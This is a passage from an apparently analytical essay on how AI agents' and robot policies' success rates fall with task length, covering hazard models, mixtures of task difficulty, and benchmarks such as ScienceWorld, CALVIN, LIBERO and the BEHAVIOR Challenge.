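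The hazard is 1% at every step of an easy task and 20% at every step of a hard one. The pooled hazard falls only because the hard tasks drop out. Demographers have known this effect for decades. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person's risk may be declining, but the pattern could equally come from two groups with constant risks, one high and one low, if the high-risk group returns to prison early. The paper also shows that a pooled hazard can fall for a while when the hazard is constant in one group and rising in the other.

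When the steps of a single task differ in reliability, the agent succeeds less often than its average reliability predicts. Suppose a 50-step task has 5 critical steps with a reliability of 0.9 and 45 routine ones with a reliability of 0.999. The agent completes it 56% of the time, slightly less than the 58% that its average reliability predicts. The number of critical steps that a longer task adds matters more. Moving the table ten paces further from the microwave, for example, adds ten ALFRED actions but probably no critical ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that in text written by language models, errors concentrate in a few key tokens whose number grows more slowly than the text, so accuracy falls less steeply than *p*ᴴ. If the same is true of an agent's actions, a 100-step task might have 6 critical steps instead of 10, and the agent would complete it 48% of the time instead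 of 32%.

The mix of easy and hard tasks may also change with length. If 20% of the 10-step tasks are hard but 80% of the 50-step tasks are, the agent's success rate is 74% at 10 steps and 12% at 50. A constant hazard fitted to the 10-step result predicts 23% at 50 steps, so the hazard would appear to rise even though it doesn't rise in any individual task.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which compares 10 models over 23,392 runs, reports both kinds of departure. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. Long tasks were about four times as long, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22%. Averaged over all 10 models, success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% that the formula predicts. Part of this gap comes from averaging strong models with weak ones, which has the same effect as averaging easy tasks with hard ones.

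*Beyond pass@1* attributes the steep declines to errors that are correlated across steps. But correlation alone should make the declines less steep, because errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs error-free. Other evidence in the study suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. If the tasks differed only in length, the first subtask would fail about equally often at every length.

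### Telling the explanations apart

A single success rate is compatible with any of these explanations. The table lists five possible reasons why an agent completes 51% of 10-step tasks, and what each implies for longer tasks and for a second attempt at the same task.

| Reason for the 51% | Success at 50 steps | Both of two runs succeed at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has *p* = 0.934 and the agent repairs nothing | 3% | 26% |
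| Every task has *p* = 0.90 and the agent repairs 34% of errors | 3% | 26% |
| Every task has a hazard that grows in proportion to the step number | almost 0% | 26% |
| Every task has the falling hazard of the pooled example | 30% | 26% |
| Half the tasks have *p* = 0.99 and half have *p* = 0.80 | 30% | 41% |

Testing at a second length separates only some of these reasons. An agent that repairs a third of its errors has the same success rate at every length as one that makes a third fewer errors and repairs none. To distinguish them, a researcher has to insert an error and see whether the agent fixes it. A hazard that falls over the course of every task produces the same curve as the mixture, so testing more lengths can't distinguish those two either.

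Repeated runs of the same task distinguish the falling hazard from the mixture. If all tasks are equally hard and the runs are independent, two runs of the same task both succeed 0.51 × 0.51 = 26% of the time. In the mixture, both runs tend to succeed on easy tasks and fail on hard ones, so both succeed 41% of the time. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the outcomes of long runs as split between fine and badly derailed. They call independent compounding a useful null model, not an established law.

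*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) turns this idea into a test that works even when tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard is constant within each task, two 10-step runs of the same task are exactly as likely to both succeed as one 20-step run is to succeed, because *p*¹⁰ × *p*¹⁰ = *p*²⁰. The 41% in the table is therefore also the mixture's success rate on 20-step tasks. If the hazard rises within tasks, two successes at 10 steps are as likely as one at some length below 20, and if it falls, that length is above 20. The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a 20-step task behaves like a 10-step task that continues.

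Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), replaced the constant hazard of the earlier essay with a falling one because it better fitted curves of success against human working time. Zhao proves that such curves can't establish that the hazard falls, since tasks with constant or even rising hazards can produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty. When Zhao applied the test to repeated runs from the same source of data, it found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a hazard that rises for at least part of the task. In the newer release, the results depended on how the human times were obtained.

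Even for those five models, the results could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as a run goes on or that the longer tasks are harder for agents than their human working time suggests. To tell which, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, which keeps the task's difficulty fixed while its length changes.

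## Benchmarks split into short, medium and long tasks

Zhao's proposal to cut the same task off at several lengths would need new experiments. An easier design uses existing benchmarks. Researchers sort the tasks by required length, divide them into groups and compare success between the groups. The lengths come from reference solutions, so an agent's struggles on a task can't move it into the long group. But each group contains different tasks, so a gap in success between groups may come from differences other than length.

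### Seventy-five household tasks

*CausGround* (2026) applies this design to VirtualHome, with 25 tasks in each group. Short tasks have 3 to 6 reference actions, medium ones 7 to 10 and long ones 11 to 22. The agent sees an image of the room, chooses one action, such as opening the fridge, then sees a new image. The study compares plain planners, which are off-the-shelf models that can read images, with the same models given a set of rules. The rules come from earlier interactions and state what must be true for an action to work and what the action changes. All three models are from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 family.

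| Model | Planner | Short (mean 4.28 actions) | Medium (mean 8.12) | Long (mean 13.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Plain | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | With learned rules | 80% | 32% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Plain | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | With learned rules | 84% | 60% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Plain | 56% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | With learned rules | 88% | 44% | 28% |

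These success rates are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with one run on each of 25 tasks per length, so the plain 27B planner completed 15 short tasks, 7 medium ones and 3 long ones.

Under the constant-reliability formula *p*ᴴ, the plain 27B planner's results imply per-step reliabilities of about 0.89, 0.85 and 0.85 at the mean lengths of the short, medium and long groups. A single value of 0.86 would predict 13, 7 and 3 completed tasks, very close to the actual counts. These estimates are slightly high because tasks within a group vary in length and the shorter ones supply more of the successes. The agent could also retry failed actions, so the estimates include its repairs. Its limit was 20, 40 or 60 attempts depending on the group, or between four and five per reference action in each.

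The good fit is only weak support for the formula, because 25 medium tasks were unlikely to contradict it even if it were wrong. With 7 successes in 25 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 14% to 48%. Per-step reliability on the medium tasks could therefore be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.91, which predicts a success rate of 4% to 30% on the long tasks. The hazard could rise or fall considerably between 8 and 13 steps without being detectable in these data. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 310 medium tasks.

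The drop from 15 short successes to 3 long ones is too large to put down to chance, but the drop from 7 medium successes to 3 long ones could be chance. So could the plain 35B-A3B planner's apparent improvement from medium to long tasks, since it completed 4 medium tasks and 5 long ones.

The learned rules make the decline steeper in percentage points but gentler relative to the success rate on short tasks. Averaged over the three models, the plain planners fall from 48% on short tasks to 11% on long ones, a loss of 37 points that leaves them with less than a quarter of their short-task rate. With the rules, the average falls from 84% to 31%, a loss of 53 points, but the planners keep more than a third of their short-task rate. The loss in points is a poor guide here because a planner that starts at 48% can lose at most 48 points.

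One failure in the study suggests that missing knowledge, and not only random slips, could explain the decline. A plain planner that had to sit on a chair picked out the right one but kept trying to sit down without first walking over to it. An agent that doesn't know it has to be near the chair will fail this task every time, however short the task is. Longer tasks usually involve more kinds of action, and so more rules that the agent might not know. Success would then fall with length even if the agent never made a careless error. Running the same tasks repeatedly would help to distinguish the two causes, because an agent that lacks the knowledge will fail the same tasks each time.

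*CausGround* also reports progress scores, which don't always rise and fall with success. The plain 9B planner completed one medium task and no long ones, but its average progress rose slightly, from 18.1% to 18.9%. For the plain 35B-A3B planner, progress rose from 30% to 44% while success rose by only one task. This matters for ScienceWorld because researchers usually publish only progress scores for it.

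### Progress scores in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld awards up to 100 points per run for reaching milestones on the way to the goal. Lin and colleagues sorted its 30 task types into short, medium and long groups by the average length of the solver's path, and published agents' scores for each group. These results date from 2023 and mostly use GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed, so they are useful for comparing the groups but not for judging what agents can do now.

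In 2026, Jeong and colleagues used the same split, again with GPT-4, to test the State-Centric Decision Process. In this process, the agent states a condition it wants to bring about, acts, and then checks whether the condition holds. The table combines results from both studies.

| Agent | Short types (mean 11.8 steps) | Medium types (mean 28.6) | Long types (mean 94.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 48.8 | 44.0 | 21.1 |
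| Reflexion | 71.5 | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| SwiftSage | 92.2 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| Plan-and-Act | 60.5 | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| State-Centric Decision Process | 73.7 | 53.5 | 50.4 |

ReAct agents write a thought before acting, and Reflexion lets them try again up to three times, with notes on what went wrong. Plan-and-Act agents make a plan first. SwiftSage combines GPT-4 with a small model that Lin and colleagues trained on the solver's own solutions.

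These are progress scores, so they can't be converted into per-step reliabilities. Lin and colleagues found that most of ReAct's runs levelled off at an intermediate score short of 100, so its success rates must be well below its scores.

The decline is also very uneven. ReAct loses 5 points between the short and medium types and 23 between the medium and long ones, while Reflexion loses 36 points and then 5. SwiftSage scores higher on long types than on medium ones but, unlike the other agents, it learned from correct solutions to the same types of task. On boiling a substance, which takes the solver 108 steps on average, SwiftSage scores 97 and ReAct scores 3.5. An agent trained on a long procedure apparently has little trouble completing it.

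Jeong and colleagues write that their method's lead grows with task length, but their evidence for this trend is weak. The method beats Plan-and-Act, the strongest rival in their comparison, by 13 points on short task types, 7 on medium ones and 16 on long ones. The lead is largest on long types, but there are only three groups, and it shrinks from short to medium. The comparison also leaves out trained agents such as SwiftSage, which scores 83 on long types, well above the new method's 50.

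The averages hide large differences between task types of similar length. ReAct scored 8 on identifying the stages of an organism's life, which takes the solver about 16 steps, but 89 on finding out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, which takes 29. Lin and colleagues warn that length doesn't necessarily indicate difficulty, since some tasks need more common-sense knowledge. The life-stages type seems to contain one specific obstacle. Reflexion and two older agents that don't use GPT-4 also scored exactly 8 on it, as if all of them had reached the same early milestone and then stopped.

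Dividing each of the three groups in half makes it easier to see where ReAct's score falls.

| Average length of the solver's path | Number of types | ReAct's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 to 12.6 | 5 | 62 |
| 13.6 to 16.3 | 5 | 35 |
| 20.8 to 25.6 | 4 | 45 |
| 29.0 to 40.0 | 4 | 43 |
| 65.0 to 84.9 | 6 | 20 |
| 88.9 to 132.1 | 6 | 23 |

The score drops sharply within the short group, rises a little, and drops again between 40 and 65 steps, a range that contains no task types. If each extra step carried the same risk, the score should keep falling between 75 and 110 steps, but the longer half of the long types does no worse than the shorter half. However, each row has only four to six types, so a single unusual type can move an average by 10 points or more.

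### Where to cut

Where researchers split a benchmark can change the result. Lin and colleagues' border between short and medium lies somewhere between 16.3 and 20.8 steps. If they had put it at 14 steps, four task types would have moved from the short group to the medium one. ReAct would then have scored 61 on short types and 39 on medium ones, a fall of 22 points instead of 5 from the same runs.

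Other studies divide ScienceWorld's tasks at different lengths. *CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023) divides 18 types of task into two groups at the median length of 37 steps. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks at 24 and 40 actions. *PACE* (2026) gives only the median length of each group.

| Study | Environment | Short | Medium | Long |
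|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CausGround* | VirtualHome | 3 to 6 | 7 to 10 | 11 to 22 |
| Lin and colleagues | ScienceWorld | 7.0 to 16.3 (averages per type) | 20.8 to 40.0 | 65.0 to 132.1 |
| Majumder and colleagues | ScienceWorld | Under 37 | No such group | 37 or more |
| Nie and colleagues | ScienceWorld | Up to 24 | 25 to 40 | 41 to 100 |
| *PACE* | ScienceWorld | Median 18 | Median 25 | Median 57 |

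Majumder and colleagues count a 35-step ScienceWorld task type, such as measuring the melting point of a known substance, as short, while Lin and colleagues count it as medium. Lin and colleagues sort whole task types, so every boiling task is long, but Nie and colleagues sort individual tasks and put three boiling tasks in their medium group.

The labels mean even less across environments. The long tasks in VirtualHome average 13.3 actions, and the short types in ScienceWorld average 11.8. An agent that fails most long tasks in one environment and another that does well on short tasks in the other may have been given tasks with the same number of steps.

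The choice of tasks can affect a study's results more than the cutoff between short and long ones. Majumder and colleagues took ReAct's scores from Lin and colleagues' results, but their averages differ, at 37.6 for short task types and 21.5 for long ones. The short average is low mostly because they left out some task types, and their cutoff of 37 steps has little to do with it. Applying the same cutoff to all 30 types gives ReAct a short average of 48. Majumder and colleagues dropped the four electricity types because the simulated circuits depart from standard electrical conventions. All four take fewer than 37 steps, and ReAct averages 69 on them.

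*PACE* shows how selecting tasks for technical reasons can also change the makeup of the long group. The study kept 12 types of laboratory procedure. It left out the plant and genetics types because they would have added about 550,000 possible commands to the model's choices, and the inclined-plane types because some of their reference solutions run to 333 actions, over the study's limit of 150. These choices are reasonable, but they remove seven of the 12 types that Lin and colleagues count as long. The five that remain are mostly about heating and cooling, and ReAct's average score on them in the 2023 results is 11, compared with 21 on all 12 long types. An agent like ReAct would therefore seem about half as good at long tasks only because the mix of tasks had changed.

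### Long tasks are different kinds of task

Task length and task type are hard to separate in ScienceWorld, as a result from Nie and colleagues shows most clearly. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on ScienceWorld solutions and tested it on 30 tasks it had not trained on, ten from each length group. They trained the model three times with different random seeds, so each group has 30 runs. A run succeeded if the agent reached the full score within 100 actions.

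Nie and colleagues trained one set of models only on short tasks, using 11 complete solutions, and another on tasks of mixed length. They also placed each model at every point along the reference solutions and recorded how often its next action matched the reference.

| Length group | Completed after short-only training | Matching actions | Completed after mixed training | Matching actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
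| Short | 26 of 30 | 87% | 13 of 30 | 82% |
| Medium | 15 of 30 | 65% | 9 of 30 | 83% |
| Long | 5 of 30 | 66% | 5 of 30 | 81% |

Nie and colleagues don't attribute the fall from 26 to 5 to length alone, because length varies with the kind of task in their sample. Of the ten short tasks, four are on mixing chemicals, four on melting and two on freezing. Six of the ten medium tasks and four of the ten long ones involve boiling or growing a plant, which none of the short tasks do. The medium group has no mixing tasks. If the short-only training set had a similar makeup to the short test tasks, the models first encountered boiling and plant-growing in the test, and some of the failures on long tasks would be due to unfamiliar work.

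The share of matching actions supports this reading for part of the decline. After short-only training, it falls from 87% on short tasks to 65% on medium ones. Earlier errors can't explain this drop, because the model starts from a correct position each time, so individual steps in the medium group must be harder for it or less familiar. Between the medium and long groups, the share hardly changes, but completions still fall from 15 to 5. That fall could come from a larger number of equally difficult steps, or from the limit of 100 actions, which leaves no room for error on a task whose reference solution has 100.

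With mixed training, the share of actions that match the reference is nearly the same in all three groups, but completions still fall from 13 to 9 to 5 as tasks get longer. This suggests that the number of steps matters by itself. The evidence is weak because the kinds of task still differ, each group has only ten distinct tasks, and an action that departs from the reference may still be good.

Mixed training also shows that the decline can become gentler because models get worse at short tasks. The gap between short and long tasks shrinks from 21 completed runs to 8, but the models completed fewer short tasks and no more long ones than before. A report that gave only the slope would make this look like an improvement.

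The 2023 scores show a similar pattern across all of ScienceWorld. ReAct did badly on most task types involving heat, whatever their length. It scored 7 on using a thermometer (21 steps), 6 on measuring a known substance's melting point (35 steps) and 3.5 on boiling (108 steps). It scored 42 on the three types involving inclined planes, which take the solver about 102 steps on average. A task's topic predicts these scores better than its length does.

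Majumder and colleagues' agent keeps written notes on which actions helped and which didn't, and carries them over to later attempts. They suggest that it did poorly on boiling and freezing because it had to keep measuring the substance's temperature and never managed to, so its notes contained nothing useful about the problem.

Elsewhere the notes helped a lot, especially on long types. On its first attempt, without notes, the agent averaged 54.7 on short types and 42.5 on long ones. After practising in ten other versions of the simulated laboratory and then attempting each task up to five times, it averaged 71.0 and 68.0. The gap shrank from 12 points to 3, but scores on the long types split into high and low. The agent scored 100 on both genetics types, which have the longest solver's paths in the benchmark at over 130 steps, but between 10 and 16 on boiling, freezing and growing a plant.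 The average of 68 is far from all of these scores, and length does not explain the low ones, since the agent got full marks on the longest tasks.

Jung and Jung measure a task's length by the longest chain of actions that must happen in a fixed order. On the task types where this is easy to check, it does no better at explaining the scores. Mixing chemicals has the longest chain, at 8 actions, and ReAct scored 51 on it. The two life-stages types have the shortest, at 2 actions, and ReAct scored 8 on one and 28 on the other.

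### Software, web research and documents

*Beyond pass@1* is the largest study of this design outside simulated homes and laboratories. Its 396 tasks, all built for the study, require agents to use tools to edit code, search the web or process documents. Each of the four length groups has 33 tasks from each field, so the mix of fields is the same at every length. This removes one form of the problem that affects ScienceWorld. The study groups tasks by estimated human working time instead of steps, with boundaries at 5, 30 and 120 minutes.

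| | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all fields | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Progress score, software | 90% | 59% | 57% | 44% |
| Progress score, web research | 80% | 72% | 59% | 63% |
| Progress score, documents | 74% | 69% | 66% | 71% |

The figures are averages over ten open models using the simpler of two agent designs, which accounts for about half of the study's 23,392 runs. All ten models did worse on very long tasks than on short ones, but almost all of the decline happened between the short and long groups. Six models did better on very long tasks than on long ones, including Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 37% to 55%. The 95% interval for a single model's figure can extend up to 10 points either way, so many of these rises could be chance, but they don't fit a curve that falls at a steady rate.

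The effect of length varies between fields far more than the average suggests. Agents' progress halved between the short and very long groups on software tasks but fell by only 3 points on documents. Some models also have a very large gap between fields. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, completed 12% of the long and very long software tasks but 68% of the web research tasks of those lengths. The overall effect of length that the study found therefore depends heavily on its mix of fields.

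The flat result for documents may be due to measuring task length by how long a person takes. According to the study, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. This is because a person has to read every page, but an agent can load a file in one call. Document tasks may therefore get much longer for people without getting much longer for agents. A long document task can need about as many calls as a short or medium task in VirtualHome.

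Even if each length group has equal numbers of tasks from each field, the groups still differ within a field, because longer tasks call for different skills as well as more work. A short software task is to fix a single function, a long one is to add a login system across several parts of a program, and a very long one may be to convert a program from an old version of Python to a new one.

A trial before the full study used 19 tasks, fewer than two per combination of field and length. Splitting a small benchmark this way can leave too few tasks in each group to support reliable conclusions.

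| Progress on software tasks | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (19 tasks in all fields) | 97% | 30% | 25% | 68% |
| Full study (132 software tasks) | 90% | 59% | 57% | 44% |

In the trial, agents' success rates seemed to fall sharply on medium software tasks and recover on very long ones. In the full study, the drop was much smaller and there was no recovery. The set of models changed somewhat between the two, but a more likely reason for the difference is that one or two tasks can't represent a whole group. The trial had more than 1,300 runs, but repeating the same few tasks doesn't show much about how agents would do on other tasks of the same length.

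The trial also showed that running tasks in order of length can bias the results. Three of the models ran on free accounts with a daily limit on requests, which they used up after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. The missing runs were therefore nearly all long, which inflated these models' apparent success rates by up to 15%. The affected runs were discarded, and the full study used paid accounts. Any benchmark that runs its tasks in this order can lose its long tasks in the same way, so a study should report how many of its planned runs finished in each length group.

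## Robot benchmarks that chain several instructions

When researchers split a benchmark by task length, the short and long groups contain different tasks. Robotics researchers often instead give a robot several instructions in a row and record how many it completes, so success after one instruction and success after five come from the same runs.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of this kind that uses a simulated robot arm at a desk. The desk has a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three coloured blocks, and the robot receives instructions in everyday language for 34 kinds of task. In one chain, the robot must open the drawer, push a block in, take the block out, stack it and close the drawer. An evaluation uses 1,000 different chains of five instructions. The robot gets the next instruction only after the simulator detects that it has completed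 the current one, and its first failure ends the chain.

### Success at each position

Papers that use CALVIN report the share of chains in which the robot completed at least one instruction, at least two, and so on up to five. Write *S*ₖ for the share with at least *k*. These shares form a survival curve, like the share of patients still alive after one year, two years and so on. The chance that the robot completes instruction *k*, given that it got that far, is

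*S*ₖ / *S*ₖ₋₁, with *S*₀ = 1,

and the hazard rate at that position is one minus this chance.

The table compares the best result in the original paper with one of the strongest recent ones, from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| Instruction | 2021 system: share of all chains | 2021 system: success if reached | Xiaomi-Robotics-0: share of all chains | Xiaomi-Robotics-0: success if reached |
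|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 26% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 20% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 19% | 92.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 16% | 88.1% | 95.1% |

Both systems become less likely to succeed with each successive instruction. If the 2021 system had kept its 49% success rate throughout, it would have completed 2.8% of the chains instead of 0.08%. But only the drop from the first instruction to the second is well established. About 26 chains reached a fourth instruction and 5 reached a fifth, so the later decline could be due to chance.

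Xiaomi's system reaches the later instructions in a chain often enough for its failure rate there to be measured. It never failed on the first instruction, and it failed 17, 23, 34 and 45 times on the second through fifth. A constant success rate of 97.5% per instruction would produce the same share of complete chains, but it would also produce 25 failures on the first instruction rather than none.

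The two results come from different tests. CALVIN has four versions of the desk. The 2021 system trained on the version used in its test, while Xiaomi's trained only on the other three. On the harder test, with a desk version it had not trained on, the 2021 system completed the first instruction in 20.2% of chains, the first two in 0.2%, and the first three in none.

Most papers also give the average number of instructions completed, which equals the sum of the five shares, as *MAST-VLA* (2026) explains. The average doesn't show where chains end, but it helps to catch errors. In one of the tests, Cai and colleagues list shares for an earlier system, FLOWER, that add up to 4.74, but they give the average as 4.67, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

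### How much one instruction contains

A CALVIN instruction is a far larger unit than a step in ALFRED. The robot receives motor commands 30 times a second, and evaluators allow 360 of these control steps, or 12 seconds, for each instruction. A full chain of five instructions can therefore take up to 1,800 control steps, or one minute. A model can make fewer choices than this by choosing several commands at once. One of the robot models evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026) chooses eight at a time, so it makes at most 45 choices per instruction.

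Each instruction has its own 12-second limit, so the decline in success along the chain can't come from the robot running out of shared time. The robot can also miss a block and try again within the limit, so the successes at each position include some in which it recovered from an error.

### Why later instructions fail more often

Each instruction starts from the state in which the previous one ended. The evaluators put the arm in a neutral position before each chain, but not between instructions. For example, the simulator counts a drawer as open once the robot has pulled it out by 10 cm, and the next instruction begins at once. If the robot must then pick up a block, its gripper may still be at the drawer handle, and the block may be in an awkward position because the robot pushed it earlier.

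Mees and colleagues found that the early system's performance depended heavily on the arm's starting position. The system had learned from recordings in which people moved the arm freely, and it seemed to rely on the arm's position instead of working out the task from the instruction. This probably explains much of its drop in success after the first instruction.

The robot's memory can carry over too. *EnerVerse* (2025) describes a model that trained on separate single-task clips but kept its memory when a new CALVIN instruction arrived. Its developers considered this a handicap. In the *RoboSeed* evaluation, by contrast, the model's stored data reset between instructions. Two papers that use the same chains can therefore test different things.

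The kinds of instruction also change along the chain, so leftover state isn't the only possible cause. For example, an instruction to put a held block into the drawer can't come first, because the robot must already be holding the block. Mees and colleagues also removed chains that were impossible, cyclic or repeated similar tasks, which may have changed the mix of instructions further.

Success can depend heavily on the kind of instruction. In *RoboSeed*, the model completed 46% of instructions to push a block left or right, but 94% of all others. These sideways pushes made up about a tenth of the instructions it attempted and just over half of its failures. If they were 8% of first instructions and 12% of fifth ones, success would fall from 90.6% on the first instruction to 88.7% on the fifth, even if the model did equally well on each kind at every position.

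That model's success hardly changes along the chain, as the table shows. The other three rows come from *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which re-ran three published systems on chains in the unseen scene. XR-0 is apparently Xiaomi's system.

| System | Success on instruction 1 | 2, if reached | 3, if reached | 4, if reached | 5, if reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-0 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 94.6% |
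| FLOWER | 99.5% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| X-VLA | 95.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Model in *RoboSeed* | 88.9% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |

The success rate per instruction declines much more often than it stays flat. Cai and colleagues compare their system with earlier ones in 20 rows of CALVIN results. In every row, the success rate on the fifth instruction, among runs that reach it, is lower than on the first. For XR-0 and FLOWER, the rate also keeps falling after the second instruction, so the move away from the neutral starting position can't fully explain the decline.

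To separate the effect of leftover state from that of the mix of instructions, researchers would need to publish success for each kind of instruction at each position. *RoboSeed* gives totals by kind and totals by position, but its developers had no record of individual chains, so they could not break down success by both at once. Another test would give the robot the same fifth instruction twice, once in the scene it had left behind and once in a tidy scene with the arm in its neutral position.

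### Near the ceiling

Several recent systems are close to CALVIN's maximum average of 5. Xiaomi's system averages 4.75 in a scene it hasn't trained in and 4.80 in one it has. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026) reports an average of 4.78, with an 89.7% success rate on "the fifth task". CALVIN's success rates are cumulative, so 89.7% is the share of chains the model completed in full, and its success rate on the fifth instructions it reached must be higher.

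The same cumulative figures can make an equal improvement on every instruction look like a particular improvement on long tasks. *EquiVLA* (2026) reports that a change to a robot model raised the share of complete chains from 48.5% to 64.3%, the largest gain at any position, and suggests that the change reduces the build-up of errors. But a model that improved from 86.5% to 91.5% on every instruction would gain 5 points at the first position and about 16 at the fifth, which matches the reported gain. *π_RL* (2025) similarly reports that extra training by trial and error helps more as chains get longer. To support a claim about error build-up, a paper has to show a gain in the success rate at a position, counting only the attempts that reached it.

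CALVIN can still reveal a decline in a system as good as Xiaomi's, because 1,000 chains are enough to tell 17 failures from 45. If a much better robot failed 5 times on the second instruction and 10 times on the fifth, its failure rate would have doubled, but CALVIN couldn't reveal the decline because a difference that small could easily be chance.

Testing longer chains would help more than testing extra chains of five, which can't show how success rates change after the fifth instruction. If Xiaomi's system kept completing 95% of instructions after the fifth, it would finish about 68% of ten-instruction chains. If its failure rate instead kept rising by about one percentage point per instruction, as it roughly does over the first five, it would finish about 58%.

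### One success rate per suite in LIBERO

LIBERO, another simulated benchmark for robot arms, has a suite of ten long tasks called LIBERO-Long. In one task, listed in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025), the robot gets a single instruction to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) uses limits of 220 to 300 steps for three suites of shorter tasks and 520 steps for LIBERO-Long.

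Papers usually report one success rate for the whole suite, which doesn't show where runs fail. The model in *RoboSeed* completed 460 of 500 runs on LIBERO-Long, or 92%. If every task had two parts, the robot could have completed each part about 96% of the time, or it could have always completed the first part and failed the second in 8% of runs. The hazard would be constant in the first case and rising in the second, but the suite's score would be the same.

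A comparison with the shorter suites can't provide this information, because they contain different tasks. The gap between suites can also change with the test conditions. The *RoboSeed* model scored 97.6% on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of mostly single-part tasks, almost 6 points above its score on the long suite. When the evaluators changed conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's starting position, it scored 75.4% on Goal and 75.5% on Long. The gap disappeared presumably because these changes caused far more failures than the extra length did.

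Current models have little room to improve on the ordinary version of LIBERO-Long. *Foresight* (2026) measured 53.0% for OpenVLA, an older open model, while Xiaomi's system scores 97.2%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six current models differ by only 1.58 points on average across LIBERO's suites, although the long suite still separates them best.

### Household tasks lasting several minutes

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition, tests robots on much longer tasks than either benchmark. The 2026 challenge has 100 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot that moves between rooms. People operating the robot by remote control took an average of 5.86 minutes per task, which is more than 10,000 control steps and about six times the maximum for a CALVIN chain.

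*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the highest-scoring entry on the public test, which completed 454 of 1,000 runs (45.4%). Its progress score, the average share of goal conditions met, was 64.1%. On the organisers' hidden test, its success rate was 32.05% and its progress score was 49.75%. Memory limits forced the team to submit a much smaller coordinating model, which may explain part of the drop. The same project's system completes 95% of runs on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of short tabletop tasks, but the household tasks also require the robot to navigate and use more kinds of skills.

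Scores on the BEHAVIOR Challenge have risen quickly. In 2025, when the competition had 50 tasks, the winner completed 12.4% of runs on the hidden test, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. On the public versions of those tasks, the best 2026 entry completed 41.4% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. The 2026 entries also had less time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that the organisers cut the time limit from twice the length of the human demonstrations to one and a half times. The limit still depends on the task, so longer tasks get more time.

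The organisers rank entries by progress score, which they consider a smoother and more reliable measure than success. The drawback is that a team can rank higher while completing fewer runs. In the 2025 public results, the winning team had a progress score of 26% and completed 11.2% of runs, while a team from NVIDIA had a progress score of 18% and completed 14.4%. In 2026, the best entry met 84% of the goal conditions for storing food but completed the whole task in one run out of ten.

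Neither score shows where in a task the robot fails, and the goal conditions often lack the fixed order needed for a survival curve like CALVIN's. Results for individual tasks suggest that the number of stages is a poor guide to difficulty. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the previous winner's account, describes turning on a radio as a simple task and cooking a hot dog as a complex one with many steps. The best 2026 entry completed both in all ten runs, but it cooked bacon only twice and never made a pizza.

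## Experiments that lengthen or shorten the same task

The strongest test of whether length matters by itself is a controlled experiment, in which the researcher builds versions of one kind of task that need 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and gives them all to the same agent. If success falls as the number of steps grows, the reason can't be that the long tasks are of a different kind from the short ones. Comparing different kinds of task doesn't rule this out. Cooking a hot dog and making a pizza, for example, differ in more than the number of stages, so if a robot always manages one and never the other, we can't tell whether length is the reason.

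Tasks that researchers can lengthen at will tend to be artificial. Lengthening a task also tends to change something else, such as how much the agent has to read or remember. These other changes cause much of the disagreement between the experiments.

### A running total with the plan supplied

An agent usually has to decide what to do and then do it, and a longer task can make both harder. Sinha and colleagues tested only how well models carry out a plan. They gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because they supplied both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only had to work out the next sum.

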